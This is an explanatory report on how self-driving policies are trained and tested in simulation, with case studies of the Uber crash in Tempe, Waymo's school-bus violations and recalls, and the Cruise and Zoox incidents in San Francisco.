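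| Failures (% of segments) | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Distance covered, all (% of human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98 |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88 |

(The "all" segments come from a different set of recordings, so those rates need not be the lowest.)

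In the hardest 1% of segments, the combination failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than cloning. This is good evidence that a simple safety reward helps where examples are scarce. Across all segments, however, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than the combination and covered more distance. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues found that a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

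Training on harder scenes also reduced failures without any reward. Cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes when trained on all the data, and in 5.79% when trained on the hardest 10%. When it was trained on only the hardest 1%, its failure rate rose to 7.66%, while the combined method failed in 3.61%.

Even the hardest segments are mostly scenes that a human driver got through, because the classifier selects segments where a planner would fail. The policy crashed during training only in simulation, where the other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the car did.

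### Reconstructed scenes and self-play

Lu and colleagues' policy received positions and speeds instead of camera images. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a policy that drives from cameras. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from new positions. They picked 4,305 risky scenes in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing.

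With imitation alone, the collision ratio was 0.229, or about 77 of the 337 test scenes. With reinforcement learning alone in the last stage of training, it was 0.143. Four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation gave the best result, 0.089, or about 30 scenes. Eight steps for each step of imitation gave 0.125.

The policy can't learn every kind of escape in these scenes. An episode ends with a penalty if the car strays too far from the human's path, which discourages wide swerves. The episode also ends at the first contact, because the rendered images become unreliable after that, so the policy never practises what to do after a collision. That is when a Cruise robotaxi went wrong in San Francisco in 2023.

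In self-play, one policy controls every road user in a simulation and learns from all of their experiences, without any recorded driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues ran 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Their simulator, Gigaflow, rewards reaching a destination and penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other things. Each road user gets its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. As a result, the policy's training includes many dangerous situations.

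Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised planners on the benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on Waymo recordings). It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle drove into the car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. The researchers also report more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, but there the policy was driving among copies of itself.

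Others have had less success with the method. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks a tenth of the size. These policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. In *DriveZero*, letting the policy control up to ten other vehicles as well as its own did not consistently help.

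A policy trained purely by self-play can also learn habits that work among copies of itself but not among people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) penalised a self-play policy during training for departing from a model that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. They tested the policy in 10,000 scenes where everyone else followed a recorded human path. It caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for pure self-play and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. However, it left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play.

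### Generated crashes

A third approach is to generate dangerous scenes directly. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's system produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, move other road users, or replay a real drive but change the car's decision. Waymo's examples include a vehicle going the wrong way, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo says that reconstructed scenes break down visually when the car departs too far from the recorded route, and that its model stays realistic. But Waymo gives no failure rates and no comparison with real crashes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the generated scenes improve the driving.

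Peng and colleagues use real crashes instead. In their system, CrashSim, a model trained on images and text picks a plausible conflict between road users in an ordinary nuScenes scene. CrashSim then finds a similar case in a small library of reconstructed crashes and steers a traffic generator towards the same sequence of events. The library can be small because the generator learns from ordinary driving how traffic normally moves, and needs the crash records only for the final seconds. The resulting dataset, nuCrash, has more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. Peng and colleagues report that it showed clearer differences between five planners than the original nuScenes scenes did.

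### How simulated road users behave close to a collision

A simulated crash depends on what the other driver does in the last second or two. In another invented example, a policy pulls out 30 m in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and stays in its way. If the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², it needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 m to stop.

| Simulated driver | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
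| Brakes immediately | 15 m | Stops with 15 m to spare |
| Brakes after 1.5 seconds | 22.5 + 15 = 37.5 m | Hits the car at about 38 km/h |
| Repeats the recorded path | Does not brake | Hits the car at 54 km/h |

The same decision by the policy can look harmless or dangerous depending on how the other driver reacts. If training uses drivers whose reactions make pulling out look harmless, the policy learns that pulling out is fine, and a test with the same kind of driver will confirm it.

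Replayed road users make some policies look worse than they are. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their combined method, and in 15 of them a replayed road user hit the car after it had left its recorded path. Adversarial imitation, which stays closer to that path, had 6 such cases in 40. Some of these may be real mistakes, such as slowing down in a junction with traffic behind, but replay can't show whether the driver behind would have braked. In Sisask and colleagues' results, even the recorded human paths count as collisions in 0.61% of Waymax scenes, which is more than Gigaflow's 0.43%, so differences this small are weak evidence about safety.

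Simulated drivers that follow hand-written rules tend to err in the other direction. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) calls the standard rule-based models "overly accommodating". Self-play can produce a similar problem. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Two copies of the policy can drive safely like this, but a human on the main road would probably keep going. Gigaflow's pedestrians are unrealistic in another way. According to *SHRED* (2026), they move under the same dynamics as its cars, so they presumably can't jump back or step sideways as a person would.

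Learned road users are not reliably better. SMART, a learned traffic model, had the highest realism score on a standard Waymo benchmark. In one scene in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), its left-turning vehicles failed to give way to oncoming traffic and several collided. This is only one example, but it shows that a model with a high average score can still behave badly in a conflict.

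The most direct evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who compared the last four seconds before impact in real and generated crashes. Real drivers braked increasingly hard as the collision approached. In crashes from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the car under test. Such crashes test whether a planner can escape an attacking vehicle, which is a different skill from dealing with a driver who has noticed the danger too late. CrashSim's vehicles braked much more like the real ones, partly because real crash records guide the generator and the comparison appears to use the same kind of records.

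Common measures of realism may penalise the right behaviour. *CCFM* (2026), which presents another crash generator, scores realism by how closely the simulated accelerations and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) match the original recordings. If those recordings contain only ordinary driving, a simulated driver who brakes as hard as possible will count as unrealistic.

Waymo has tried to avoid this problem by fitting its simulated drivers to dangerous events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes models of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, with response times calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions. This seems like the right kind of data, but the models are proprietary.

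### Does closed-loop training make causal modelling unnecessary?

Lu and colleagues argue that a policy trained in closed loop can learn how observations, actions and outcomes are causally related, and is less vulnerable to spurious correlations. In recordings, something the driver knew may have influenced both the action and the outcome. In simulation, the policy chooses the action from its own input, so the action is an intervention, and training can estimate P(outcome | do(action)) for that input by trying the action repeatedly. A policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on would hit a simulated pedestrian and lose points, so training can discourage this behaviour without anyone drawing a causal graph or identifying the light as a spurious cue.

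Gigaflow is the best evidence for this view, since its policy had no human driver to copy and still did well on three outside benchmarks. The results of Lu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues are weaker evidence. Both teams measured collisions, which could fall for many reasons, but did not measure which cues their policies used. Both also kept an imitation term, so spurious cues from the recordings can still influence the policy.

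The opposing argument is that a simulator contains only the causes its makers put in, and the Tartu study has several examples. In the early simulations, every car responded identically to steering and acceleration commands. Policies trained there made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the response is more complicated. More driving in the original simulator could not have taught the policies about variation in the response, because there was none. Sisask and colleagues solved this by varying the response at random by up to 10% and hiding the variation from the policy.

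The simulator also penalised running a red light only when a car crossed a coloured line in its own lane, so the policy sometimes drove round the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations inspected. The simulator had no penalty for ignoring give-way lines, and hiding these lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one of the 63 encounters.

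The Tartu simulator also reports nearby road users even if they are behind a wall or a vehicle. A policy trained in it would detect a child behind a parked van, so it would not need to learn to slow down for the van itself. Although Gigaflow hides some objects, its policy receives other vehicles' positions and speeds but not their lights, so it cannot learn what a tail light or an indicator means.

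Explicit causal modelling has the same limitation. Huang and colleagues, for example, decided in advance that lane centres and the predicted movements of other road users should determine the path. Any cause they left out is missing from that part of the training. Human recordings have an advantage over both approaches because they contain the effects of causes nobody thought to list. This may be why 30 minutes of human driving improved a policy that already had the equivalent of 60 years of self-play.

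Closed-loop training therefore seems a good remedy for policies that copy the driver's last action, but not for causes missing from the simulator. Engineers still have to decide which causes matter, but they do so when they build the simulator.

Researchers could measure how much the missing causes matter close to a crash by running the same planners through the same near-crash scenes twice, once with road users learned from ordinary driving and once with road users fitted to real crashes. If the planners crash about equally often and in the same scenes, more driving in existing simulators is probably worthwhile. If the results differ, policies in the first simulator have been trained and tested against road users who don't react like real people, and more simulated miles won't correct that.

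## Situations the software left out: Tempe in 2018 and school buses in 2025 and 2026

The designers of a driving system also have to decide what other road users might do, and they can leave out something that later happens. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after its software failed to predict that she would cross its lane. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The public records of these cases show what the software did and sometimes which rule was responsible, but they don't show what data the companies trained their models on or whether gaps in that data played a part.

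### Tempe, second by second

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

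The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". To predict the object's path, it used a goal, based on the object's class and location, and a tracking history of the object's earlier positions. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and predicted that it would stay where it was.

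| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
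| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, in its way |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded her tracking history whenever it reclassified her. A single position doesn't show movement, so the software often treated her as stationary although she was walking. At an assumed pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, in the last 2.5 seconds before the crash.

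Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane because the wrong classification had led it to assign her the wrong goal.

### Location in place of intent

The software in the Tempe crash could classify objects as pedestrians but never classified the victim as one. One passage of the NTSB's final report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. The report's analysis instead treats the misclassification and the lack of a rule for pedestrians outside crosswalks as separate faults. That fits better with the design described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, in which the software could recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk but did not assign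 them a goal. It could still predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so a correct classification would have helped only if it had been steady.

In effect, the software used a person's location to guess their intention, which resembles the wiper example. A person's intention influences both where they stand and where they go next, so standing near a crosswalk is a useful sign that somebody is about to cross. Location is also a fair guide for people on the pavement, most of whom don't step into the road between crosswalks. But once somebody is in the middle of the road, their distance from the nearest crosswalk does little to predict whether they will keep walking.

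Uber's software left out this situation even though the company had experience of it. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber even used motorised dummies to train the operators for such encounters. The company's recordings therefore probably included many people crossing this way, but more recordings would not have changed a design that assigned these people no goal.

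### The delay before braking

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would only sound a warning and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

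The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, and it could have stopped in about 42 m within the same limits. A correct prediction at that moment could therefore have prevented the collision, while removing the one-second delay alone would have made only a modest difference.

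Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British test centre tested the standard car on a track, it also avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

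### The human supervisor

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

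The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's limited oversight. People are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, yet Uber relied on the operator to step in when its software failed. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators.

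Uber then changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show which were necessary. Uber also knew this scene when it made the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other scenes.

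### Cars that stopped for the bus and set off again

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

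In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

Waymo attributes this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software classified a car as blocking one, it moved the car on. The feature was not new, but Waymo says the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The new method sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

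A bus may be stationary because children are boarding or because something is blocking it. Moving the car out of the way helps if the bus is blocked but is dangerous if children are boarding. The bus's lights and stop arm distinguish the two cases, but it is unclear from the recall report how much weight the new prediction method gave them. It may have relied on a spurious cue, such as the bus's lack of movement, but that is a guess. According to Waymo, the fault came from two parts of the software in combination, and tests of either part alone could easily have missed it.

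Imitation of human drivers is another possible explanation, though nothing in the public record connects Waymo's violations to recordings of drivers illegally passing school buses. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. A policy that copied local drivers might learn to pass buses too.

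### Austin after the update

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. It stops the car from prioritising getting out of the way when it should wait for a school bus. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted more violations than Waymo's 12. It had listed 19 incidents, according to an NHTSA official's email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). At least seven of these are missing from Waymo's count, either because they led to no citation or because Waymo didn't attribute them to this fault. Ekbatani reports that five violations happened after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The installation took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

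The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses carry children, and Waymo refused. In early December, the district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test, and Waymo brought two cars. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the test as joint data collection on light patterns and conditions, and said its cars' performance had improved materially since the update.

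The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test. This isn't surprising, because a parking lot has little of the traffic that might make the software classify the car as blocking somebody, though it is a good place to check whether the car recognises different buses and lights. Also, even 100 approaches without a mistake would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

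By mid-January the district's count was 24. One of the new cases had a different immediate cause from that in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on this incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. An empty Waymo car coming towards a stopped bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed.

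In this case, the software stopped the car and sent the right question to a human assistant, who answered it incorrectly. Correcting the priority-vehicle rule would not prevent this. The preliminary findings don't explain why the assistant gave that answer or describe what the assistant could see. The NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a recall query doesn't mean NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that, in its filing, NHTSA dates most of the incidents in its earlier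 investigation to after 17 November 2025 but keeps the totals confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

### Why the counts are hard to read

Anything besides the update that affects violations and changed over the same period can confound a comparison of the number of violations before and after the update.

The school calendar is one example. According to Hoodline's *Austin ISD Video Shows Waymo Passing Stopped School Buses* (2025), classes in Austin began on 19 August 2025, one day before the faulty release. Violations would have risen after the summer with any software that sometimes passed stopped buses, because many more buses were running. A count from the previous spring would be a better baseline. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any happened before the August release, the release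 can't be the only cause.

Holidays also affect the figures after the update. The district's letter of 20 November cited 19 incidents in about 13 weeks of school, or 1.4 a week. The count then rose by five in just under eight weeks, or 0.6 per calendar week, a fall of more than half. If schools were closed for three of those weeks (an assumed figure), the rate was 1.0 per school week, a fall of less than a third.

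The difference matters because the numbers are so small. If violations occurred independently at the old rate, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about 3% over the full eight weeks but about 30% over five school weeks. A 3% chance suggests that the software had improved, but at 30% the low count could easily be luck.

The size of Waymo's fleet changed too. In October, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the system. The December recall covered 3,067, though part of the difference may be a better count. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026), the 2,895 vehicles in the new query are nearly three quarters of Waymo's own fleet, which implies a total of about 3,900. A larger fleet encounters more school buses, so violations can increase even if each encounter is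 safer.

Better reporting can also raise the count. Austin put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, well before the update, so this should affect its figures less than those of districts that rely on witnesses. But after the publicity in October, staff probably paid more attention to Waymo cars in the footage. Published counts also use different definitions and dates. NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin, while news reports in November 2026 still gave the district's old figure of 19.

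NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update is also hard to interpret, because the period after the update was much longer. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents, with 49 in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September and 17 November, and 51 in the 50 weeks after that. Most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 5.4 to 1.0. The statement shows that the update didn't end the violations, but not whether they became less frequent or whether the original fault caused the later ones.

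Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March may be better evidence of improvement, because the period includes perhaps 20 weeks of school. At even one violation a week, going that long without one would be extremely unlikely. But Bot Mutiny could not verify the claim, and a lack of citations doesn't rule out violations. If the claim is right, the improvement came months after the November update, so a later change to the software or to remote assistance may have caused it.

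### What would show whether the fix worked

The most useful figure would be the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, for each software version. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the main data needed to calculate this rate, including how often each car had encountered a stopped bus and which software it had at the time of each incident. NHTSA also asked when each car had requested remote help.

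Even this rate can mislead if the cars start driving on different roads. In this invented example, the update halves the risk on every type of road:

| | Encounters before | Illegal passes before | Encounters after | Illegal passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane streets | 800 | 8 (1%) | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Wider roads | 200 | 10 (5%) | 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) | 3,000 | 55 (1.8%) |

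The number of violations triples and the overall rate stays the same, because the cars now meet most buses on wider roads, where the risk is higher. The backdoor formula corrects for this by applying the new rates to the old mix of roads, which gives 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 0.9%, half the original 1.8%. Waymo or NHTSA would need to correct the same way for cities, times of day and anything else that affects the risk and changed between the two periods.

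Waymo installed the new software gradually in November 2025, which allows another comparison. For almost two weeks, cars with the old and new software drove at the same time, with the same school calendar and publicity. If Waymo chose the order of installation more or less at random within each city, comparing the two groups would remove most of the confounding. However, the comparison is weak because there were few incidents in so short a period.

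Waymo could get more data by running both versions in simulation on every recorded encounter with a stopped bus, which would be an intervention on the software version. This works well for the car's decision to move off, but less well for what follows, because replayed road users don't react to the car.

These comparisons would test the whole update, which also included other improvements around school buses. To learn whether Waymo corrected the stated defect, investigators would need the logged reason for each pass. If the software no longer classifies the car as blocking a priority vehicle while it waits for a bus, that defect is probably gone, even if other violations continue. Violations with a different cause, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant, need a separate fix.

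### Smoke as a missing category

In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 105 of its robotaxis on public roads. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* traces the recall to an incident on 20 June, when an empty robotaxi approached a fire hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox said it knew of no similar cases. The software could already detect emergency scenes, and the update enabled it to detect heavy smoke and respond to it in certain situations.

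The remedy suggests that the earlier software had no adequate way to represent smoke, though smoke may have appeared in its training data. Comparing the number of incidents before and after the update wouldn't show whether it worked, because only one case is known and months without another would be likely either way. To test the update, Zoox would have to stage or simulate smoke of different densities, and include fog and steam to check that the cars don't brake unnecessarily.

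## Robotaxis that moved again after an impact

A system's designers can also fail to cover collisions. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and moved off again with her trapped underneath. On 8 May 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in the same city began to move while a scooter rider lay on the ground beside it.

Most public information about the first crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's utilities regulator. One, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, is mainly about what Cruise told the authorities. The other, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, covers the technical causes, but Cruise redacted large parts as confidential. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, by the legal scholar Smith, criticises these redactions and notes that Exponent is known for working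 with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline and disagrees with some of their conclusions.

### From the first collision to the final stop

The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, with traffic coming the other way in front of her. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, threw her into the robotaxi's path and later fled. The times below count from the robotaxi's own impact:

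| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision | |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
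| 0 | Robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly before the first collision. According to Exponent, it checked whether either would cross the robotaxi's planned path, but not whether they might hit each other. It therefore found no conflict, although its predictions indicated a collision between them almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her.

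Checking every pair of road users would take more computing, but not an unreasonable amount. With 30 road users nearby, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Predicting where a struck person will land is much harder, but a car can slow down without that prediction.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

In a blog post about the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first collision. It calculated that, to avoid her, the software had to command full braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when the car was 6.55 m away. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to detect her before braking. Braking sooner than the Cruise car did could still have made the impact less severe.

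Koopman uses the same figure to argue that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had responded at once. He also thinks the software should have treated the first collision, and the Nissan's hard braking after it, as signs of danger.

The disagreement is mostly about when the car should have started to react. The car had 2.9 − 0.78 = 2.1 seconds between the first collision and the last chance to brake. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 23 m from the eventual point of impact when the Nissan hit her, and it needed about 6.5 m to stop. Software that recognised the first collision and started braking within two seconds would have stopped the car in time, assuming she landed in the same place. This supports Koopman and is hard to reconcile with Exponent's view that reacting to the first collision might not have been enough.

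A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake, together more than the 2.9 seconds available. Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that the robotaxi could speed up towards a pedestrian because it predicted with confidence that she would be gone in time, but then judges its late braking by human reaction times.

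Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up before anybody was hurt. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian spent crossing its lane. He considers this a possible violation of California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce their speed. A lower speed would also have left more time to respond to what followed.

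Koopman reports that Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But collisions between other road users have since knocked people or objects into robotaxis again. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026, in which a turning car hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas the following month, after a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo.

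### How one error led to the next

The dragging had different causes from the impact. Exponent traces it through these steps:

1. Within a second of the first collision, the software's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent. It still detected that something was occupying the road ahead, which triggered the late braking, but it had no reliable position for her.
2. Just before contact, she was largely hidden from the lidar sensors that supported collision detection. Only one raised leg was in their view, bent outwards towards the next lane.
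3. The collision detection system registered the impact and used the latest tracking data to work out where on the car it had happened. Because the data placed her beside the car, the system classed a frontal impact as a side impact.
4. Cruise's collision protocol prescribed a less drastic response for this side impact. Instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, the car had to stop in the outermost lane.
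5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The software therefore rejected the car's position and moved it on.

The car stood still for only 0.05 seconds. As it pulled over, the pedestrian's body resisted its movement and a wheel slipped. The left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, so the software entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a malfunction, and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software was responding to an apparent fault in the car and never recognised that somebody was underneath.

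The system stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its choice of manoeuvre because, as a sensible precaution, the protocol treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Here the system got her position wrong, whereas in Tempe a wrong classification had led to a wrong prediction.

Steps 3 and 5 were both necessary for the dragging, if Exponent's account is complete:

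pull over = (impact classed as a side impact) AND (current position rejected)

Correcting either error would have kept the car still that night. If the same crash had happened in the left-hand lane, correcting the impact classification would still have helped, but correcting the map would not, because the car would have had a real reason to look for another place to stop. A rule against moving until somebody had checked around the car would have worked even with both errors.

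### Which parts were learned

Exponent reports that a deep-learning model predicted the movements of other road users. The model may have been trained on few collisions, because recordings of ordinary driving contain almost none. In those recordings, when a car and a pedestrian seem to be heading for each other, one of them nearly always stops. But Cruise did not publish its training data, and the software's failure to consider a collision between a car and a pedestrian could equally have come from the planner's design.

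The car's response after the collision appears to have followed written rules. Exponent describes fixed categories for the object, the place of impact and the severity, with a prescribed manoeuvre for each outcome. It also reviewed Cruise documents that justified where the car was allowed to pull over. The map label was stored information, neither a rule nor a prediction. Redactions hide most details of how the tracking and impact detection worked, so the public can't tell how much of either was learned.

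### The scooter rider beside the Zoox

The second incident was much less serious. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), an e-scooter rider ran into an empty, stationary robotaxi and fell directly next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Zoox found that when a vehicle was stationary, moving at less than 0.5 metres per second or about to set off, its software could stop detecting a person lying at certain places right beside it. The vehicle might then drive on. Zoox said the circumstances were rare and the risk did not occur at higher speeds, partly because the software is very unlikely to lose track of a person while the vehicle is moving.

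Its other reason was that a separate system detects impacts and notifies a remote team. This is less reassuring, because the May incident began with an impact and the robotaxi moved anyway. The recall report does not state whether the system detected the scooter's impact. It also does not state whether a notification keeps the vehicle stopped until somebody replies, which matters more than the notification itself.

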